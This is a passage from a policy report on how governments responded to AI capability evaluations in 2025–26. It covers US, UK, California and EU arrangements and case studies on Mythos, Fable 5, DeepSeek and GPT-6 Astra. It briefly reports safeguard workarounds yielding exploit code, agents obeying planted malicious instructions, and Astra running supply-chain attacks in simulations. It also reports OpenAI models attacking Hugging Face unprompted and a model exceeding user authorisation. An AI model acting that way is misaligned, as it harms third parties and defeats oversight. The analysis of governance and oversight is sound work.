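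In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit rejected the agency's specification for the crash-test dummy. A dummy could have a stiff neck or a flexible one and still meet the specification, so two laboratories testing the same car could measure different forces on the head. The judges accepted that a government can require manufacturers to invent a safety device, but not that it can also make them invent the test for it. They told the agency to delay the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued a better specification. One judge partly dissented because he thought the delay would "postpone indefinitely" a device that could save lives. In 1973 the transportation secretary, Claude Brinegar, told a senator that the dummy had become the agency's main concern.

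AI evaluations have a similar problem, because a model's score depends partly on elicitation. If a duty depended on a fixed score, a developer could raise much the same objection as the car makers, at least where the law requires objective standards, as the American car safety law did.

Crash tests also had physics behind them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers know which factors matter. Accident records later supported the tests. In head-on collisions between American cars of equal weight, belted drivers in the car with the better test score had, on average, a 15 to 25% lower risk of dying. Capability scores have no such theory or record to support them.

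The two histories seem to conflict about whether good tests must come before legal power because they involve different kinds of decision. A drug regulator weighs a large file of evidence and can ask for more, so it can work with imperfect tests. A car maker has to meet a numerical standard, so everyone must be able to measure it in the same way. An AI law that let officials weigh the evidence could therefore take effect sooner than one based on a fixed score, but it would give officials more discretion and leave developers less sure whether they complied.

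### Five predictions

The argument survives best in a narrower form. Without a power and a procedure, most capability results will change little. Where a government has a suitable power or faces public alarm, it may act quickly, but not necessarily because of what the test found. This leads to five predictions:

1. The strength of a result will be a weak predictor of action. A strong result might be one that several independent teams obtained on a difficult, realistic test. If governments usually acted on such results and left weaker ones alone, even when their powers were similar, this would count against the prediction. A dozen cases could reveal only a very large difference, since even the 73 city trials could easily have missed a moderate one. A weak relationship could also have a good explanation, because a high score says little about several of the steps between a capability and real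 harm.

2. Governments will act sooner on results that fit powers they already have. This is partly obvious, since passing a law takes time. A more demanding version is that the response will follow the available power even when another remedy would suit the hazard better. An agency with export powers will restrict exports, for example, even if most of the likely misuse is at home. It would count against the prediction if governments regularly designed new remedies to fit the hazard, and did so about as quickly as they used old powers.

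3. Governments will respond more to incidents than to scores. Drug law followed this pattern, and Dave and colleagues note that regulators can't observe a model's capabilities directly, so they rely on public signals such as incident reports and news coverage. The order of events can mislead here. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, the White House completed its testing framework weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, but the June order had already called for a framework. Several binding actions that followed a test result with no recent incident would count against the prediction, as would serious incidents that brought no response.

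4. Action will cluster in political windows. Since windows are easier to identify afterwards, anyone checking this should list the elections, budgets, summits and other dated windows beforehand. Suppose the listed windows cover a quarter of the year and a government takes eight actions. If the timing were random, we would expect about two of them to fall inside a window, and five or more would do so only about 3% of the time. Actions spread evenly over the year, or following soon after results whatever the political calendar, would be evidence against the prediction.

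5. Evaluators close to government will get better access to models but lose some freedom to publish and some independence. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, covers one possible case, involving the US Commerce Department's testing centre. The prediction would be wrong if evaluators inside government published unwelcome results as often as outsiders with similar access. The UK AI Security Institute's report on Zero Energy is already some evidence against it, because the institute had access before release and still published a result that was awkward for the developer.

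## Where AI test results enter government

How a government responds to a capability result depends partly on the rules already in place. A duty to report obliges someone to pass the result on, and a duty to act obliges someone to respond to it. A law can also give officials a power to act, which they may choose not to use. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into well-defended networks. Under a duty to report alone, officials would learn of this, but the developer could still release the model the same day.

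The table shows the main routes by which AI test results entered government as of early December 2026. A developer can always hold back its own model, so the last column covers only people other than the developer.

| Route | Who tests | Who receives the result | Published? | Must action follow? | Who else could stop or delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber review | Federal officials | Security agencies, the White House, the developer | No | No | Nobody under the order itself |
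| US testing centre | The centre's staff | The developer and federal officials | Not since June 2026 | No | Nobody |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute's staff | The developer and the British government | Often | No | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, sometimes with outside help | The public and a state office | In summary | Only what the developer has itself promised | Nobody directly |
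| EU AI Act | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | The AI Office | Sometimes, in summary | The developer must reduce serious risks | The European Commission |

### The US executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to reach the government another way.

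The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government up to 30 days' access before an early release to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. Designating a model as covered doesn't oblige the developer to hand it over or the government to act. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

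The order's main response is better defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners. With early access, they could use a model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The US cyber security agency was directed to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools.

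This response suits the hazard fairly well, because a repaired flaw stays repaired, while holding back one model does little once a competitor releases a similar one. But a small hospital may not have the staff to make the repairs. The order relied on existing funding, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

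The Congressional Research Service also says the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short. Developers have some reason to hesitate, because federal systems holding sensitive details of their models would attract attackers and because reviewers might ask probing questions about training data.

Refusing may be harder in practice than the order suggests. The government has other powers over AI companies, and it used one in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". His description goes beyond the text of the order, but a developer might reasonably worry about how officials would treat it if it refused. If so, the government has more influence over releases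 than the order gives it, but no rule for when a test result should lead officials to use that influence.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on time and presented it to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. Nolan's source says it does not clearly define either condition. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration review it.

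During the review, the model reportedly stays in a secure environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees face limits on using it. These restrictions could be useful because a company can run an unreleased model internally for months, and rules about release don't cover that. However, a review that starts just before launch would miss most internal use.

The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which is a serious gap because developers can't recall them after release. But many of the strongest ones are Chinese, and their developers would have little reason to volunteer them to the US government. Nolan reports disagreement about who benefits from the exclusion. Companies with open models avoid a review, but customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

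On 9 September, 28 groups, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked the president to publish the framework. The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was the first to sign their letter. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security. But it argues that the public should know the framework's standards, requirements and structure, and that Congress needs this information to write its own rules.

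Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works on limits to executive power, had already sued four agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to request government records (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group argued that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review.

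The first release, in mid-September, ran to 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found nearly all of the useful content redacted. On 30 October, the government withheld another 30 records in full, 60 pages in total. One was the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) found no court ruling on whether withholding the records was justified.

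The government's list of withheld records includes 28 messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that name the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore using the process about five weeks before the date on the framework. The government cited only one record on the legal authority for the arrangements, a draft executive order from May. The list doesn't show whether a test result ever delayed a release or changed which partners got access.

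There are good reasons to keep the tests and detailed results secret. Developers could train their models on published tasks, and details of what a model did could help attackers. These reasons apply less to the rules on who decides and what happens after a designation. Car makers know the crash-test limits in advance, which makes it easier to tell whether the regulator applied them consistently. Without published rules, an outsider who sees a model go on sale can't tell whether it passed, failed without consequences or never went through the review.

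### The US testing centre

Before the order, AI test results reached the federal government mainly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under early agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar early access in May 2026. The centre can't order a developer to change or withhold a model. It can influence a release only by persuading the developer, advising officials who have powers of their own, or publishing its findings.

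In June 2026, the White House told CAISI, the federal AI-testing centre, to stop publishing model evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that the instruction came from administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The halt was supposed to last until agencies had carried out an executive order. They finished the order's framework in August, but CAISI still wasn't publishing in November.

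By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had few resources. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute is now also acting director.

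Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could now alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money.

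The experience of embedded units partly supports both readings. Being close to decision-makers could help the centre present its findings in time, which might matter a lot when a developer plans to release a model within weeks. But Peru's MineduLAB lost influence when sympathetic ministers left, and a centre without a permanent director or a formal reporting line seems at least as vulnerable to losing its supporters.

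So far, there is more evidence that the centre has lost independence than that it has gained influence. It has stopped publishing, and nobody has reported a larger budget or a decision that it changed because of its new position. But the publication halt came months before reports of the White House request, so the request can't have caused it. The halt is also not evidence that anyone has altered a finding. The worry is that nobody outside government could now tell if someone had. Publishing a result that embarrassed the administration or a favoured company would be good evidence that the centre could still work independently.

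In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI's request doesn't show that the centre is lenient with the companies it tests, because a developer might prefer one well-funded federal tester to several state and foreign ones.

### The UK institute and the access dispute

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. No law requires developers to give it their models, and it can't stop a release. Developers have cooperated partly because its staff find problems that the companies can fix before launch. The institute also publishes many of its results, so defenders, foreign regulators and the press can use them even if the British government does nothing.

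In September 2026, the institute temporarily lost some of this access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic had also declined to submit a model earlier that month.

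The request to let American agencies go first meant that the institute couldn't test the three models before the public had them, because the companies released all three on 22 September and even a short delay was too long. Results from later tests could still have informed users and defenders, but they could no longer have affected the launch.

The US government then reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again share models with the institute before release. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) identifies the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and reports that the change followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies that Reuters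 asked for comment responded immediately.

Better evidence came a month later, when the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy before the model's release. This showed that the institute had, in practice, regained access to OpenAI's models. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the main evidence is still the Telegraph's report.

The dispute shows that voluntary access gives an evaluator little protection. The companies appear to have complied with the US request, although the reports mention no law behind it. American agencies may have had a legitimate interest in seeing sensitive models first, since a leak could help an attacker. A fixed review period would have met that need without leaving the institute unsure how long it would have to wait.

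Butcher reports that Narayan also planned to amend Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that companies running critical infrastructure, the likely victims of an attack, would face stricter rules on reporting AI-related breaches. These reports could eventually give evaluators the incident data they need to check their forecasts, but the amendment wouldn't require developers to submit models for testing.

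### California and similar state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A computing threshold is easy to check, but it can miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

Each of these developers must publish a safety framework that explains how the company tests for catastrophic risks, which capability thresholds it uses and what it will do if a model reaches one. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment, including how much outside evaluators were involved.

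The company can publish this summary on the day of the release, so the state gets no time to study it beforehand. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Even an alarming score on a hacking test doesn't count as an incident under the law.

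Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but the law doesn't let the state block a model. If a company has promised to withhold a model that reaches a certain threshold, the law comes close to requiring it to do so. However, a company can weaken that requirement by wording its framework loosely, or by changing it and publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also small for a company that expects to earn billions from a model, though the bad publicity might cost it more.

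New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's, leaving mostly reporting requirements.

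Reporting duties are still useful. They give officials a record of what each company knew and when, which could matter in a lawsuit after an accident. They also make it harder for a developer to drop an inconvenient test unnoticed. But somebody has to read the reports. D.A.R.E. spread for years even though unfavourable evaluations were publicly available.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws. It has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

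Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The requirement to reduce risks means developers must act on test results even if no official has made a decision. But the Act doesn't set a score at which a developer must hold back a model, so a developer and the AI Office could easily disagree about how much risk reduction is enough.

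A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail and offers developers an accepted way to show that they comply. Developers that follow it set risk levels in advance, evaluate each model, and send the AI Office a report by the time they put the model on the market. They also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and agree to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

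Like SB 53, the code lets developers write much of their own test of acceptable risk. The difference is that the AI Office can question their judgement. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a date left unchanged by the amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

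If that evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, a stronger incentive to comply than California's $1 million.

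Outside evaluators' results can also reach the Commission through a formal channel. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the Commission can then open its own evaluation. A university team's result, for example, could eventually lead to a recall, though officials may decide at each stage not to continue.

The EU therefore comes closest to having both the power and the procedure that the American city departments lacked for new letters. But it has no general approval stage like the one for drugs, so a developer can put a model on the market without waiting for the AI Office's approval. The Commission would usually have to act after a release, when customers already depend on the model. For an open-weight model, a recall would come too late, because people would already have their own copies. The enforcement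 powers are also only four months old, so it is too early to judge how readily the Commission will use them.

### Federal promises and bills in Congress

The US government has added some weaker measures to its voluntary review. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under it, bad results should at least reach a company's directors, who can delay a release. But the Associated Press noted that the administration had not explained how it would check what the companies did.

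On 9 October, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters. If the government enforces this, developers will have a federal duty to report, but only after something has gone wrong, whereas a capability evaluation is supposed to give warning beforehand.

Some members of Congress want mandatory rules. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration in October to require federal safety standards and independent testing. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most advanced models under a civilian-led system. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency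 could publish more than the NSA does, but the Commerce Department's centre shows that civilian status doesn't guarantee this.

The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of some AI models before use, but it mainly addresses discrimination rather than dangerous capabilities. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing of the most advanced models.

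Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

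The government would struggle to meet the court requirement with a capability result alone. Even a perfect score on a simulated network provides little evidence about misuse, safeguards or real defenders, and the government would also have to show that the harm was imminent. By the time it had the rest of the evidence, the attacks might already have begun. Drug law avoids this problem by putting the burden of proof on the company.

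The best argument for involving a court is that the government would have to produce its evidence. Officials could not restrict a model based on a phone call or a political grudge, and a developer could challenge a badly designed test. A good evaluation might then matter more than it does under current US arrangements, because the government would probably lose without one. Congress could keep that benefit and still set a lower standard of proof, for example by letting a court order a short delay when a test shows a serious new capability and the developer hasn't yet shown that its safeguards work.

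## What governments did after particular AI findings

Most of the laws and agreements described above leave officials free to decide how to respond to a test result. This section describes how officials responded to four findings from 2025 and 2026 and, for comparison, to two incidents involving AI agents. In each case, it matters whether a government acted and whether it would have acted anyway.

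### Mythos Preview and the June executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and judged it substantially better at attacks than any earlier model. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to 12 American technology and finance companies, and later to about 40 more, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

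US officials knew about the results almost immediately. Anthropic coordinated with national security agencies, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to Washington in April to warn about Mythos. According to Small Wars Journal, the press reported that month that the NSA had access to the model. Intelligence agencies also ran Mythos against their own classified systems, and it found weaknesses within hours. Senator Mark Warner said on 11 June that the NSA's director had told him the model broke into almost all of them. Tom's Hardware notes that this was an authorised exercise in which Mythos worked alongside other tools. The date of the exercise isn't public, so we can't tell whether the people drafting the executive order knew the result.

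The White House planned to respond with an order on 21 May, and invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign it. It called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that voluntary reviews would turn into licensing and let China take the lead. Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June.

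The scaled-back order differed less from earlier plans than the cancelled ceremony suggests. A leaked draft from May was already voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. The main reported change was to the government's review period. The final order allowed up to 30 days, while the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* says the earlier draft allowed 90.

The administration justified the order by citing the need to protect American networks without burdening the industry. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the order as coming from an administration that felt it had to be seen to act but had little desire to regulate.

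The administration probably would not have issued the June 2026 order without the Mythos results. In January 2025, within days of taking office, it had revoked an earlier requirement for developers to share safety test results. The new order also covered only hacking, the danger that Mythos had made prominent. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had been working with the government on the order's approach for ten weeks, which would mean the work began around 21 April, soon after the results.

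More than 60 of the president's political allies had also urged him to make testing mandatory, and midterm elections were approaching. These pressures help explain why he was willing to act, but not why the order was about software flaws. Anthropic's conduct may have mattered as much as the scores, because a company that gives up sales to issue a warning is easier to believe than one that only publishes a number.

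The finding seems to have prompted the order, while the president's advisers and the industry determined how much it required of developers. The evidence doesn't explain the order's details, since nothing reported between 21 May and 2 June suggested that 30 days was long enough to review a model and 90 was too long.

### The ban on foreign access to Fable 5

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that a White House under pressure would improvise a response to the next AI threat if there was no orderly process. The order gave agencies 60 days to build such a process. On the tenth day, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

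Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers' report showed the model identifying several software flaws and, in one case, producing code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

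Amazon told Anthropic about the problem promptly, but the government heard about it almost by accident. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him too.

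The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived just after 5 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

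#### Three accounts of the directive

The letter didn't describe the security concern, so accounts of the government's reasons come mainly from unnamed officials. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several sources in that article said officials had told Anthropic its release would be the first test of the new order. Fox Business also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more dangerous model.

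If officials believed this, acting before a full investigation was defensible. Waiting would have left the model available to anyone who learned the technique, and a shutdown is easier to reverse than a successful attack on a bank or power grid. Officials also had reason to take Mythos seriously, because the NSA's director had described how it performed against the government's own systems.

Anthropic disputes most of this account. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It argued that a standard requiring the withdrawal of a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases if applied to everyone. A source close to the company told Fox Business that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never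 refused to fix anything.

Anthropic later published a more specific defence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same flaws. It also says that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but its claim is easier to check than the officials' claim about full access, because other people can test the competitors' products it names.

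Outside experts were mostly critical. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly available AI and stood on "very shaky legal ground". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who found it "baffling" that the government would cut off close allies while loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China. Others partly blamed Anthropic. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, said that Amodei's "fear mongering" had brought the trouble on the company.

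#### What evidence the government had

Anthropic says that the US government, AISI and private testers tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that none found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. So officials had access to some evidence about the safeguards, and it was favourable.

No published account mentions a test by CAISI or the NSA between Jassy's call on 11 June and the letter on 12 June, and a day was hardly enough for a thorough one. In its work with Mythos on classified networks, the NSA had measured what the model could do for people allowed to use it, not whether a member of the public could get the same help from Fable 5.

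More evidence was available by the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the tests supported lifting the controls but cast doubt on the reason for imposing them, because CAISI judged the original safeguards strong too. CAISI's report isn't public, so Anthropic's summary is the only account of its conclusions.

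Negotiation also helped end the ban. Lutnick cited progress in weeks of talks, and Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, quick notice of serious workarounds and computing power for its research. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement between the company and the Commerce Department. It is unclear whether the filter would have been enough without the promises. By then, the original worry about weak government defences no longer appeared in the public explanations.

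#### Would the ban have happened anyway?

Amazon's report probably determined the date of the ban, but the government might have imposed some restriction without it. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary, *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more had it. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off that company's access when asked.

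Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concludes that the directive may have been prepared in advance and that Amazon's findings were the final trigger. It also notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Post*, and that this version makes Amazon's role look smaller. Anthropic was also in a long dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, so its rivals might have received a gentler response to the same report.

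Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, though it objected to such a process becoming the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The administration had asked for a staggered release, with the government approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). This suggests that officials were worried about more than one workaround or one company, and they apparently wanted some control over the strongest models whether or not anyone had found a way around their safeguards. If so, Anthropic would probably have lost control of its release even without Amazon's report, though in a different way.

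### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American models on ability, cost, security and political bias. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

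CAISI's DeepSeek results were public, but many governments had already made their decisions. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and New York followed in February. Australia and Taiwan also restricted official use that winter. In March, even bureaus of the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, reportedly told staff not to use it on government devices. Governments usually argued that user data could reach the Chinese state and that DeepSeek's app might be insecure. These bans all came at least six months before CAISI's results, so the results can't have caused them.

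The annual defence law of December 2025, passed after the evaluation, required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models out of its systems. Bills against official use of DeepSeek had been before Congress since February, so the law may not have been a response to the evaluation. The law also defines the banned models by who made them, so a Chinese model could be banned even if it passed all of CAISI's security tests, and an American model that failed them all would not be covered.

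The administration's use of the evaluation looks more symbolic. Its July 2025 AI plan had told CAISI to study Chinese models, and when the results came out, Lutnick presented them as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The administration's policy already reflected that view. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot, but neither evaluation set a minimum score for agencies to require when buying a model.

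The evaluations seem to have made little difference to government bans, but they could still help a company choosing between a cheap DeepSeek model and an American one by showing that the DeepSeek model was easier to hijack. The case would have been a better test of whether evaluations change government decisions if CAISI had found DeepSeek unusually secure, because officials would then have had to choose between the result and their policy.

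### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

The strongest warning from a developer came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to come so close. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, escaped the browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer.

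Governments therefore had almost four weeks' public notice. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the American government was also among the small group OpenAI allowed to use Astra's full hacking abilities. The classified review set up under the June order was also operating by then.

No government is publicly known to have delayed or restricted GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's explanation of its release on 1 September mentions no government decision. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model in simulations, where it sometimes invented identities and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. Constantin (2026) reported these results on 29 September in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The model had been on sale for nearly four weeks by then and remained on sale afterwards.

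In June, the administration had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, although OpenAI had given it only the second-highest rating, "High". Astra was much more capable, but the public restrictions on it came from OpenAI itself.

Nothing public shows that Astra's Critical rating changed a government decision, though officials in June had been willing to act openly on less. They may have had little left to ask for, because Astra refused far more of the harmful requests in OpenAI's tests than Sol did, and OpenAI had already kept Astra's most dangerous abilities from ordinary users. They may also have reviewed the model in secret and been satisfied. The government's messages to developers naming approved partners ran until 17 September, so some could have concerned Astra.

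OpenAI did change its own decisions. It delayed parts of Astra's development and added safeguards, including monitoring that can stop the model mid-task. The test result wasn't the only cause. In July, OpenAI models under test had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to, and OpenAI didn't find out for a week. A spokesperson told Forlini that everything had stopped after that incident. In late September, OpenAI also dropped plans to release a newer Astra model. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) attributes that decision to the model's failure to stay reliably within what users had authorised.

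### Two responses to incidents

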